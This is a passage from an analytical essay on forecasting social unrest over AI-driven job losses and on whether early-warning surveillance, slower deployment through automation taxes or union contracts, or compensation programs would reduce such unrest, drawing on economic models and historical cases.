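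*Forecasting Social Unrest* (Redl and Hlatshwayo, 2021) used machine learning to estimate the risk of unrest in the following year, based on more than 340 economic, social and political indicators for 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. The model forecast unrest correctly about two-thirds of the time. The most important predictors included high levels of existing unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones.

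Existing unrest may be such a good predictor there because it shows which countries often have protests, but a country's average level of unrest would show that too. That would explain why existing unrest added little in the earlier IMF work. The result for food prices is more interesting because they can change quickly and everyone notices them, like the fuel prices that preceded riots in McCulloch and colleagues' study. AI has no obvious equivalent that statisticians already measure every month in most countries.

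### Very long and very short lead times

In 2010, Peter Turchin, who studies historical cycles of instability, predicted that the United States would become more unstable in the 2020s, without giving specific dates. His theory attributes instability to falling living standards, weak state finances and too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions. In 2017 he predicted more than 100 violent political events in a five-year period. Turchin (2026) reports in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the latest five-year total had just passed 100.

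Turchin deserves credit for publishing a numerical prediction that could have failed. But one success is weak evidence for a theory, especially since the total only just passed the number he set. Turchin also notes that individuals instigated most of the recent events, which he calls a new observation. A theory about broad social pressure could fit the total without explaining why so many of the events involved lone attackers rather than crowds.

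Forecasts can be fairly accurate once protests are under way. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used data from the 2024 uprising that drove out the country's prime minister. Its better model explained about 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity in data not used to fit it. The strongest predictors were highly visible repression, the number of protests already taking place and the number of deaths. This fits what happened in Chile and Indonesia, but a one-day warning after an uprising has started is too late to prevent it.

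Announcements give a little more time. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which tests forecasts of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes an earlier study of Twitter during the Egyptian uprising. The general volume of political activity didn't help to predict protests there, but a rise in posts in which people explicitly said they expected a future protest did. In France, motorists used Facebook to call for a national blockade more than five weeks before the yellow vests' first Saturday of protest. The call was public, but people often call for protests that hardly anyone attends, so it was hard to know that this one would draw a crowd.

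Some researchers now try to forecast in stages. Frank (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence*, argues that civil wars usually grow out of protests or low-level violence, and that existing models predict onsets poorly partly because they treat countries as either at peace or at war. Her "Onset catcher" predicts deaths in civil conflict where the preceding risk of collective action is high. This is sensible for civil war, but it leaves the hard problem of forecasting the first protests.

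### Why most alarms would be false

Even if an indicator is usually right, most of its alarms would be false, because unrest rarely starts in any given country and quarter. Suppose analysts track 1,000 country-quarters, and major unrest starts in 20 of them. An indicator that is right 80% of the time, both when unrest is about to start and when it isn't, would give 16 correct alarms and 196 false ones.

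| | Unrest starts | No unrest starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No alarm | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or 7.5%, are true, which is very close to the 7% that Goldstone and colleagues' model achieved between 1995 and 2004. To catch the same 16 onsets with half of its alarms true, the indicator could raise only 16 false alarms, so it would have to be right in about 98.4% of quiet quarters.

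The same arithmetic explains how a model can look far better in a study than it would in use. Goldstone and colleagues built a matched sample in which a quarter of the cases were onsets of instability, and 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth were followed by instability. When they applied the method to all countries, where onsets were much rarer, the figure was only about 11%.

Combining indicators can reduce false alarms. If analysts raised an alarm only when two independent indicators, each 80% accurate, both signaled unrest, they would expect about 13 true alarms and 39 false ones, so a quarter would be true. They would also miss seven onsets, compared with four with one indicator. But real indicators are rarely independent. Layoffs and pessimism about jobs tend to rise together, so adding the second indicator helps less than this calculation implies.

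An alarm with a 7.5% chance of being true may still be worth acting on, depending on the response. If a response would prevent half of the onsets it targeted, it would be worthwhile if an onset cost at least 27 times as much as the response. Meeting local workers or explaining a decision better could easily meet that standard. Sending riot police to 212 places to prevent eight onsets probably would not, especially since the police might provoke new ones.

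Successful responses also make forecasts harder to evaluate. If a government cancels a fare rise after an alarm and the city stays calm, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked.

### Pressure: hiring, layoffs and expectations

To anticipate unrest over AI, analysts could watch for pressure on people's livelihoods, blocked ways of complaining, and mobilization. Pressure is the easiest to measure, because American payroll records and the government's household survey both track young people's employment monthly. But the household survey counts graduates as employed even if they couldn't get the kind of job they wanted, and any alarm based on it would have to allow for the usual summer rise in graduate unemployment.

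Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly totals of job cuts attributed to AI would be an unreliable warning, since a few large companies can raise them sharply. The location of the cuts may matter more than their number. If 1,000 people lose similar jobs in one town, they can find each other, and they have fewer local employers to turn to. The 60-day notices that large American employers must give before many mass layoffs can help locate such cuts, because most states publish them with the employer's location. But they leave out small firms and jobs that nobody advertises, and they seldom show whether AI was the cause.

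Data on expectations are weaker, since most surveys about AI and jobs have been one-off. In the European data, worsening prospects mobilized people, and a single survey can't detect that change. The wording of questions also matters, since political pessimism in Jacobs's survey was associated with expecting harm to one's whole industry, not to one's own job. A useful survey would ask the same people about both kinds of harm several times a year.

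Even perfect data on pressure would forecast protest poorly, because worsening prospects had only a small effect on protest in Kurer and colleagues' study. Such data can help identify which groups to pay attention to, but it probably can't give early warning by itself.

### Blocked channels: trust and overruled votes

People who think that elections, courts, unions or councils will deal with a problem have less reason to turn to disruption. Pollsters often ask about trust in government once or a few times a year, but their questions are too general to show whether people think anyone would listen to a complaint about AI. Trust can also stay low for decades without an uprising, so a low level is little help in predicting when one will happen. A sudden fall in one occupation or town would be more informative, but national polls rarely have enough respondents to detect it.

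Overruled local decisions are a more specific indicator. Some of the November 2026 votes against data centers were non-binding, so officials may be free to ignore them. An analyst could record what happened after each vote and whether residents then protested. The analyst could also record vetoes, court rulings and state laws that override towns. No standard count of such events exists, and compiling one would require some judgment, because a governor who vetoes a moratorium is using an ordinary legal power, and people who lose a vote or a court case have not necessarily been denied a say.

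It is also uncertain whether closed political channels make unrest more or less likely. They may push people into the streets, but Chenoweth and Ulfelder found that political opportunity was the best predictor of nonviolent uprisings, and people may protest because they think they can influence the government. The most worrying sign might be a channel that recently worked and then closed. For example, residents who had stopped one data center and then lost their right to vote on the next would have a new grievance and would already be organized. This is a guess that nobody has tested on AI.

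### Mobilization: groups, strikes and new allies

Signs of mobilization are the indicators closest to unrest itself. The Crowd Counting Consortium gathers reports of American protests from news sites, organizers' social media accounts and public submissions. Its dashboard gives weekly totals and lets users filter events by issue and the wording of protesters' claims. An analyst could search for protests where people mentioned both AI and jobs, and see whether these were becoming more common or spreading to new states.

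The Consortium warns that a lack of recorded events doesn't prove that nothing happened. If reporters become more interested in AI, the number of recorded protests could also rise while the actual number stayed the same, and better reporting could be mistaken for more protest.

An indicator set to go off when Data Center Watch's quarterly count of opposition groups doubled would have given a false alarm in the first quarter of 2026. The count rose by only ten groups the next quarter, and no cascade followed.

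Strikes are easier to anticipate, since union contracts have known expiry dates. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists only stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, and a long list of expiring contracts may reflect the bargaining calendar more than workers' anger. More useful indicators for AI would be how many unions are making it a central issue in bargaining, and whether new unions are forming in exposed occupations.

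If Lohmann is right about what onlookers learn from a crowd, a change in who attends protests might be the most informative sign. If laid-off accountants or recent graduates began attending data center rallies in large numbers, scattered complaints about AI might be turning into a common one. Counts of events can't show who attends, but researchers could interview participants at protests over AI, as they have at demonstrations in Europe, and ask about jobs as well as water and electricity.

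Earlier warnings are likely to be less reliable. Recruitment might fall years before any protest, or without one ever happening. New groups and joint demonstrations would be better evidence that people were ready to act, but they might appear only weeks beforehand. Because there has been no mass unrest over AI, nobody can estimate how often any of these indicators would predict it. Analysts can at least measure false alarms now, by publishing in advance the level that counts as an alarm.

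### When early warning becomes surveillance

Officials looking for early signs of unrest can easily start treating lawful critics as threats. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on a confidential bulletin they obtained. It came from the Philadelphia Police Department's fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among police agencies. The center had searched social media for hostile posts about AI and, in December 2025, warned agencies across the country that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centers.

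The bulletin acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area. Its evidence included a post by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centers, but also a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. It listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so this category could easily include lawful protest. The bulletin also named three planned data centers as possible targets of future protests, although protests are a strange threat to include in a terrorism warning.

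The police have a legitimate concern, given the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco four months later, but monitoring critics is a very inefficient way to find attackers. Suppose that one million people criticize AI online, ten of them will attack someone, and software can classify each person with 99% accuracy. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the ten attackers. Real software would surely be less accurate. According to PauseAI, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home never explicitly called for violence on its forum. A search for threats there would have missed him, and one broad enough to catch him might have flagged most of the forum.

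Pennsylvania has made a similar mistake before. In 2010, Governor Ed Rendell apologized because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm that reported on activists, including opponents of fracking. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle he was troubled that the new bulletin associated AI skeptics with terrorists.

This kind of monitoring could add to the grievance it is meant to detect. People who attend a council meeting and then learn that the police regard their activity as a sign of extremism have a new complaint, and this time they know whom to blame. Some may also conclude that peaceful means are no longer open to them. There is no direct evidence yet that the Philadelphia bulletin had this effect. The comparison with Chile and Indonesia is imperfect, because people there were reacting to injuries, a curfew and a death, which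 are much worse than having a post read.

Surveillance would also make the data less reliable. If people expect the police to read what they write about AI, some will stop writing about it, probably the most cautious first. Officials would then see fewer complaints, and a larger share of them would be extreme. This could make the public seem calmer, and the remaining critics more dangerous, than they are. Labor statistics and anonymous surveys avoid much of this problem because they can show that an occupation or a town is struggling without identifying anyone who complained.

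## Would slower deployment reduce unrest?

One possible response to an early warning of unrest is *deployment pacing*, which means deliberately slowing or staging the use of a technology in workplaces. A government might tax automation for some years, a union might negotiate limits on new machines, or a city might cap the number of driverless taxis. Economists have worked out in some detail when slowing automation would leave people better off, but hardly anyone has studied whether it would also make unrest less likely.

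Pacing the use of AI at work differs from pausing the training of AI models. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. His reasons were security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). The delay wasn't meant to protect jobs, and it doesn't stop an employer from replacing a call center with a model already on sale.

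### Why firms might automate too fast

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, picture the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. A technology arrives that can do the work on some of the islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Nobody there will pay a worker more than the machine costs, so

- wage on an affected island = cost of doing the same work by machine × (1 + tax rate on the machine)

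In Lehr and Restrepo's model, wages in the affected jobs fall as the technology improves, and a tax slows the fall. Everyone gains in the long run, because workers move to other kinds of jobs where wages are rising. But to match what happened to Americans in routine jobs after 1985, Lehr and Restrepo had to assume that only 2.7% of affected workers moved each year. At that rate, about three-quarters of those who hadn't retired would still be in the same kind of job ten years later.

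To find the best tax in this model, they multiply three quantities for each group of workers and add up the results:

- the group's total wages, divided by spending on the technology
- how much more an extra dollar is worth to the group than to the average person
- the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%

The automation tax is worth having early on because it supports the wages of people whose incomes have dropped, and an extra dollar is worth most to them. The tax falls to zero as these workers move to other jobs or retire, because it would then support wages that hardly anyone earns.

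*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) also concludes that a government should slow automation, even if it doesn't care about equality. Workers who lose their jobs can expect their incomes to recover partly once they find new work, but they can't borrow enough to get by until then. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, so they push wages down when the affected workers can least afford it. Slowing automation moves some of the workers' income to the years when they need it most.

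*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) assumes that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Under that assumption, a robot tax helps the older workers who chose before anyone knew about the robots, but it has no purpose once they have retired.

| Study | What stops workers adjusting | Suggested tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | They change jobs slowly | 7.5–10% for a decade, then gradually less |
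| Beraja and Zorzi | They change jobs slowly and can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, near zero by year 25 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | They can't change occupation | 7%, 3% and 1% in successive decades, then zero |

MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning favor an even lower tax, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. So the economists who support taxing automation mostly want a modest tax, and three of these four studies recommend it only during a transition.

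The benefits are modest too. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years with the tax instead of 16. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Their 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation* put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how economists build the model. Lehr and Restrepo find that the tax has a larger effect on the affected workers. Automation of routine jobs left these workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, while everyone else gained 8%. The tax would have turned the workers' loss into a gain of up to 1% and reduced everyone else's gain by one or two percentage points.

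These figures describe the automation of routine work since the 1980s, which took decades. AI could spread much faster, and Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing automation brings larger gains when wages diverge faster than they did in that period.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models two speeds of AI adoption, assuming that AI will eventually do 35% of the work people do now. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, but displacement peaks at almost 9% of the workforce a year on the fast path, compared with 2.6% on the slow one. Colleges, training programs and job counselors can handle only so many people at once, and when the queue gets too long, some people give up and leave the labor force.

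If 2.6% of the workforce can be retrained each year, 8% of displaced workers drop out on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. With half that capacity, 24% and 45% drop out. Levy Yeyati also calculated what each additional displaced worker costs the other people in the queue. This cost is 1.29 years of average earnings at the peak of the slow path and 0.46 five years later. Employers who could wait five years have little reason to, because they don't pay this cost. Levy Yeyati assumed the retraining capacity rather than measuring it, so the comparison between the two speeds is more useful than the individual percentages.

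### From welfare to unrest

These models are about welfare, meaning how well off people are over their lives, and do not include protest. For slower deployment to reduce unrest, people would have to notice that their prospects were getting worse more slowly and feel less aggrieved as a result. Their grievance would have to fall enough to affect whether they protest, and the slowdown must not give other people a new grievance.

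The European survey data collected by Kurer and colleagues allow a rough test of the middle step. Suppose unemployment in an occupational class rises by ten percentage points, and a third of its members would normally protest in some way each year. If the whole rise comes in one year, their estimates imply that about 38% will protest that year, an increase of five points. If unemployment rises by one point a year for ten years, about 33.8% will protest each year, an increase of half a point, which adds up to about five points over the ten years. On these figures, a slower rise spreads protest over more years but hardly changes the total amount.

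Spreading the losses out could still matter a great deal, because a cascade depends on how many people are willing to act at the same time. A slower pace may keep a society below the tipping point if people recover between losses, by finding other work or getting used to the change. Otherwise, discontent keeps building and the society reaches the same point later. The case for pacing therefore depends on whether grievances fade, which the economic models can't show. In those models, though, people on the slower path retrain sooner and fewer of them leave the labor force, which is some reason for optimism.

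History offers a warning here. Threshing machines took decades to spread, and the Swing riots happened anyway.

### Who loses when nobody is dismissed?

The simplest way to cut jobs without dismissing anyone is attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 5% of them leave each year, and AI eliminates 400 posts. If employers cut all 400 in one year, 50 people leave anyway and employers dismiss the other 350. If they spread the cuts over ten years and hire nobody, the number of workers falls by itself:

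- workers left after ten years = 1,000 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 599

That is almost exactly the 600 employers need, so they don't have to dismiss anyone. If they cut posts faster, by 80 a year for five years, they have to dismiss 190 people.

But the 400 jobs are gone, and the people who would have held them have lost that opportunity. The table shows who holds the remaining jobs after ten years, assuming newcomers replace everyone who leaves once the cuts are complete.

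| After ten years | Dismissed along the way | Posts held by original workers | Posts held by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 599 | 401 |
| 400 posts cut in the first year | 350 | 378 | 222 |
| 400 posts cut over ten years | 0 | 599 | 1 |

Compared with the sudden cut, the slow one leaves 221 more of the original workers and 221 fewer newcomers in the occupation, so the loss shifts from older workers to young people. The occupation is practically closed to young people for ten years, though they still benefit a little because they don't have to compete with 350 experienced people looking for work elsewhere.

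The economic models mostly leave this problem out, because all three models of automation taxes assume that people starting their careers can choose an occupation the technology hasn't affected. That was reasonable for robots, since a school leaver in 1995 could avoid factory work, but it is less reasonable for AI if AI affects most of the office jobs that graduates train for. Payroll and hiring data from the United States and France suggest that employers are already adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people. A rule that made dismissals harder without creating openings would lead them to hire even fewer.

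Attrition has mixed effects on unrest. It avoids mass layoffs, the most obvious candidate for a trigger, and protects the workers who have unions and colleagues to organize with. But it adds to the scattered losses of people whom firms never hire. Discontent could grow among people in their twenties while the absence of protests makes the policy look successful.

Employers could avoid some of this by reserving openings for beginners. For example, they could offer older workers early retirement and fill 20 posts a year with newcomers. This would spread the burden more evenly, though someone would have to pay for the retirements.

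### Limits that already exist

The best-known limits on automation in the United States are in the contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that nearly 99% of voting members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) approved the contract, which covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until September 2030. According to Supply Chain Dive, the union said the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment and requires employers to consult the union much earlier when buying new technology.

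The ILA's contract allows partial automation to continue. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes they already use. They will still need fewer workers than they would without the technology, and in New Jersey the new jobs involve maintaining the equipment rather than operating it. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The contract slows the loss of work and gives the union a say in it, but it does not provide the "full protection against automation" that the ILA's president claimed.

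It is less clear that such clauses prevent conflict. IHS Markit reported before the talks began that the previous contract also banned full automation and allowed partial automation only with protections such as retraining. The dockworkers still went on strike in 2024. The clauses may have helped keep the dispute peaceful by giving the two sides a forum and a date for negotiation.

Cities and states can also limit robotaxis, because each car needs permission to use the road. In August 2023, California regulators had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while they investigated recent incidents. Their reason was safety, as it apparently was for the Chinese authorities when Wuhan's robotaxis came off the road. New York City's 2018 freeze on most new licenses for ride-hailing cars is a closer precedent, since one of its aims was to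 protect drivers' incomes. There is no good evidence on whether any of these limits made unrest less likely. They do show that a government can control how fast a technology is deployed when it needs a permit, but office software doesn't need one.

Taxes on automation are rare. Beraja and Zorzi list an excise tax on autonomous vehicles in Nevada, a cut in South Korea's tax credits for automation and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers. They also note that the American tax system favors automation. Ending that preference would slow automation somewhat without a new tax.

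Most of the recent American laws on AI and layoffs require employers to disclose more but don't require them to slow deployment. In September 2026 California passed a law requiring large employers to state in their 60-day layoff notices whether AI or other automated technology is the cause. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the notice period, the penalties and the size of layoff covered stay the same. The law takes effect in July 2027, and a similar one in Connecticut took effect in October 2026. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

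Asking employers to disclose AI-related layoffs has produced poor results so far. In 2025, New York changed its layoff notices to ask whether the cuts were related to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Meanwhile, employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for a growing number of job cuts. AI may have caused few of the New York layoffs large enough to require a notice, or employers may have preferred not to cite it on an official form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

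Even an honest notice gives workers only two months, compared with the years of delay in the economic models. It could also make protest more likely, even if the government expects it to calm people. When a notice names AI, hundreds of workers learn on the same day who made the decision and why, which gives the layoffs two features that past triggers had and AI layoffs usually lack. The risk of protest isn't a good reason to withhold notice, and two months may be enough for workers to negotiate.

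### Lost output

Slowing down a useful technology delays its benefits, including cheaper services and possibly better medicine. Levy Yeyati estimated that moving from his slow path to his fast one leaves people better off overall only if AI eventually raises labor productivity by more than 7.2%. The threshold is 12% if one counts only market output and gives no value to the free time of people who stop working.

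He compared this with outside estimates of the productivity gain, which are 1.4% based on the hours workers say AI saves them and 4.1% to 9.4% from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Most of this range favors the slower path, but the OECD estimates date from 2024 and AI has improved greatly since. If AI raises productivity by 20%, rapid adoption is clearly better in this model. But a more capable AI might also replace more workers, which would favor slower adoption. If it eventually does 45% of today's work instead of 35%, the break-even gain rises to 9.9%.

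A modest tax also reduces output less than one might expect, because it mainly discourages uses of AI that were barely worthwhile. A firm that would save 3% by replacing a team with software won't do so under a 5% tax, while a firm that would save 30% still will. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) similarly argues that the least worthwhile automation adds little to productivity but still displaces workers.

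This reasoning doesn't apply to slowing technical progress itself. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology for automating routine jobs had advanced half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation. Slower progress makes every use of a technology more expensive, including the best ones, and it raises no revenue. A long halt in AI training would therefore be a poor way to protect jobs, whatever its merits for safety.

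### Competitors who don't slow down

A company that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may lose customers and end up dismissing everyone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another reason firms don't hold back. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts all the firms that sell to them. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the demand lost to its own automation, and its rivals bear the rest. All ten might be better off automating less, but none gains by doing so alone.

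The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

- tax = total demand lost × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

With ten firms, the tax is 90% of the loss. But a tax office would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, which is hard to observe. *Position* (2026) argues instead for taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A token tax would be easier to collect because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. However, it would tax a nurse who uses AI to write up notes at the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace its clerks.

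Industry-wide rules keep domestic competitors from undercutting each other by automating faster. For example, one contract bars full automation at ports from Boston to Texas. Foreign competition is harder to deal with. A city can cap robotaxis without losing taxi rides to another country, but a country that slows the use of AI in programming or translation may lose that work to one that doesn't. Its programmers would then lose their jobs anyway, and people would probably blame foreigners. Pacing seems most practical for work that has to happen in a particular place, such as driving, nursing and unloading ships.

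### Years of waiting

A slow transition might produce more total grievance than a fast one. A sudden layoff is terrible but brief, whereas under a ten-year plan, all 1,000 workers in the earlier example might spend a decade wondering whether they will be among the 400.

A credible schedule is the best answer. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, if workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for about five years and then phases it in. This amounts to announcing its arrival in advance, so that people can save and look for other work. An employer could also guarantee that nobody will be dismissed, which would end the uncertainty for existing staff, though not for young people hoping to join them. Protection from the technology has to end on time, because workers who expect it to last have less reason to move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo find that the tax on the technology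 should then fall faster.

Governments may not be able to keep such a promise. Guerreiro and colleagues show that even a well-meaning government would be tempted to extend a robot tax each time it was due to fall, because there would always be some workers it could help. Governments can also move faster than they planned. In 1990 Colombia planned to open its economy to imports gradually, but it removed most of the barriers within two years because the government feared that firms wouldn't take a slow reform seriously and that opponents might stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that Colombia should have cut tariffs much more slowly, with a quarter of the original level still in place after ten years. But their calculation leaves out the political risk that worried the government.

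### Does delay reward disruption?

If a government slows automation after a riot, other groups may conclude that rioting works. This concern is reasonable, since the Swing riots may have slowed the spread of threshing machines and the French government dropped its fuel tax after violence in Paris. Concessions may also fail to end the unrest, as happened in Chile and France.

A government can weaken this incentive by announcing, before any disruption, that a temporary tax or a limit on layoffs will apply if, for instance, employment in an occupation falls by more than a set percentage in a year. Job losses would then trigger relief, and burning a building would not bring it any sooner. However, employers could reclassify jobs to avoid triggering the rule, and a rule based on existing jobs would again miss the people firms never hired.

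Dockworkers who strike and residents who vote against a data center are using legal means, even if their actions are counted as disruption. A government that ignores them to look firm teaches people that legal means don't work. Refusing every demand because some protesters were violent would also let a small minority decide what everyone else gets.

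## Would compensation reduce unrest?

A government can let firms adopt a technology and compensate the people who lose, rather than slow its adoption. *Compensation* means money, services or guarantees for people who lose from a change that benefits others. It might leave them less poor, change how they vote, or make them less likely to protest or riot, and a program can have one of these effects without the others. Nobody has tested whether compensation prevents unrest over automation, so the evidence comes from losses with other causes, such as coal mine closures, budget cuts and failed monsoons.

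### Hardship: who got help when imports took jobs

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for their retraining and extended their unemployment payments while they trained. For workers to qualify, a group of them, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether imports or a move abroad had contributed to the layoffs.

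The program seems to have helped the workers it accepted, at least for a while. Some of the department's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and the economist Benjamin Hyman used this to compare similar workers with and without help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. However, an official evaluation in 2012 found that participants had earned less than comparable workers over four years, partly because many spent some of that time in training.

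But TAA reached very few of the people who lost out. In its last years only about 100,000 workers a year became eligible, and many of them never enrolled. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, yearly government payments in American communities rose by about $58 per resident, and only 23 cents of that came from TAA. Disability benefits, which aren't tied to trade, rose more than 30 times as much. The program's authorization lapsed in July 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers.

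A similar program for AI would probably miss even more people. Someone would have to show that AI had caused a layoff, and employers in New York have so far not cited AI on any official layoff notice. Graduates who were never hired could not petition, because they would not have been laid off.

### Votes: coal miners and a deal they helped write

Compensation can change votes. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American presidents lost support in places where workers had lost jobs to foreign competition. Between 2000 and 2004, however, the loss of support was smaller where the government had approved more of those workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

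In 2018 Spain's Socialist government went further and negotiated compensation before the jobs disappeared. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) describes six weeks of talks with unions and mining companies that ended in an agreement to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. An estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger ones got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining. The government also promised the mining areas money for new businesses and environmental restoration, which brought the package to €250 million over nine years.

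Spain held an election six months after the agreement. Bolet and colleagues compared 108 coal-mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. Support for the Socialists had moved in parallel in the two groups since 2008, but in 2019 it rose by about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The gain is small, but governments usually lose votes where jobs disappear, and this government was closing the main local industry.

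The unions seem to have been important to this result. They had helped negotiate the deal and held local meetings to explain it, so miners who distrusted the government could hear the terms from people they trusted more.

It would be hard to do the same for AI. The package cost about €149,000 for each job lost, although much of the money was for the towns. At that rate, compensating a million workers would cost about €149 billion. Spain also knew years in advance which mines would close, and nearly all the job losses were in a few places with strong unions.

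The election result doesn't show that the agreement prevented unrest. In 2012 Spanish miners fought the police with homemade rockets over cuts to coal subsidies. Nothing similar followed the 2018 agreement, but the industry employed far fewer people by then, so it might have closed quietly anyway.

### Disorder: what happens when governments take money away

Votes and unrest don't always change together. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth note earlier research showing that governments typically don't lose votes after cutting their budgets, but they found that deep cuts were followed by considerably more unrest.

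"Austerity and Anarchy" counts the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in *New York Times* articles for 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when government spending rose as a share of the economy. Moderate cuts made no difference. Countries averaged 2.7 events in years with cuts of more than 3% of GDP, and about four in years with cuts of 5% or more.

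Recessions could explain this pattern, because they cause both cuts and anger. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked for cuts that had another cause. Governments tend to copy their neighbors' past budget decisions, which shouldn't depend on how angry people are at home, so the researchers used those decisions to predict cuts. By this estimate, a cut of 2.5% of GDP added 1.7 events per 10 million people, more than tripling unrest from its average of 0.72. The simple comparison gave an increase of only 0.16, or about a fifth. Governments may avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make the simple estimate too low. Even so, the tenfold gap makes the true size of the effect very uncertain.

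The research also found that tax increases had little or no effect on unrest, although the yellow vest protests are an obvious exception. A government that pays for compensation by cutting other benefits may therefore risk more unrest than one that raises taxes. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies repress protest before it grows.

But this evidence is about withdrawing support, and adding support may not have the opposite effect. People notice losing a benefit they had counted on more readily than they credit a government for a new one, so a generous AI payment could itself lead to unrest if a later government cut it.

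### Poor relief in England

England offers a longer test. From 1601 to 1834, under what historians call the Old Poor Law, each parish had to tax property to support its poor. In 1803 this relief was worth about 9% of the income of the poorer half of households, and nearly 32% of the income of the poorest 30%, according to Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*

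Greif and Iyigun (2012), in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, compared relief in 39 counties, in six years between 1685 and 1815, with the number of food riots that followed each of those years. One standard deviation more relief per person was associated with about 53% fewer food riots. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had any riots, but not how many it had once one occurred. In terms of thresholds, relief may have deterred the first rioters but done little to stop a cascade that had already begun.

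The result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when Greif and Iyigun allowed for changes over time that affected every county, and regained it when they left out the last period, 1816 to 1830, in which counties with more relief had more riots. They explain the reversal by arguing that officials had stopped using relief to keep order and that relief had begun to increase the population, which left more people poor. That may be right, but leaving out a period that contradicts the result makes it less convincing. Parishes may also have raised relief after 1815 because people were desperate, in which case the relief wouldn't have caused the riots.

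The awkward period is also the one that matters most for automation, because the machine-breaking Swing riots began in 1830. The main results also concern riots over food. Of 101 major riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, 21 were about food and 13 were against new technology. Cheap bread might calm people who are rioting over food without making weavers accept power looms.

### A job guarantee in India

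The most careful evidence that support can reduce violence comes from India. A national program introduced between 2006 and 2008 guarantees every rural household up to 100 days a year of paid work on public projects. Because the program started in some districts before others, researchers could compare them.

In *(When) Do Anti-poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur used local-language newspapers to count attacks in the conflict between the government and Maoist insurgents. There were 619 violent incidents in 2008, 57% fewer than the 1,440 they estimate would have occurred without the program. Almost all of the reduction came from the half of districts where the state worked best, as measured by how many villages had things like a paved road and a primary school. In the other half, the program had essentially no effect, presumably because much of the work or money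 never reached the villages.

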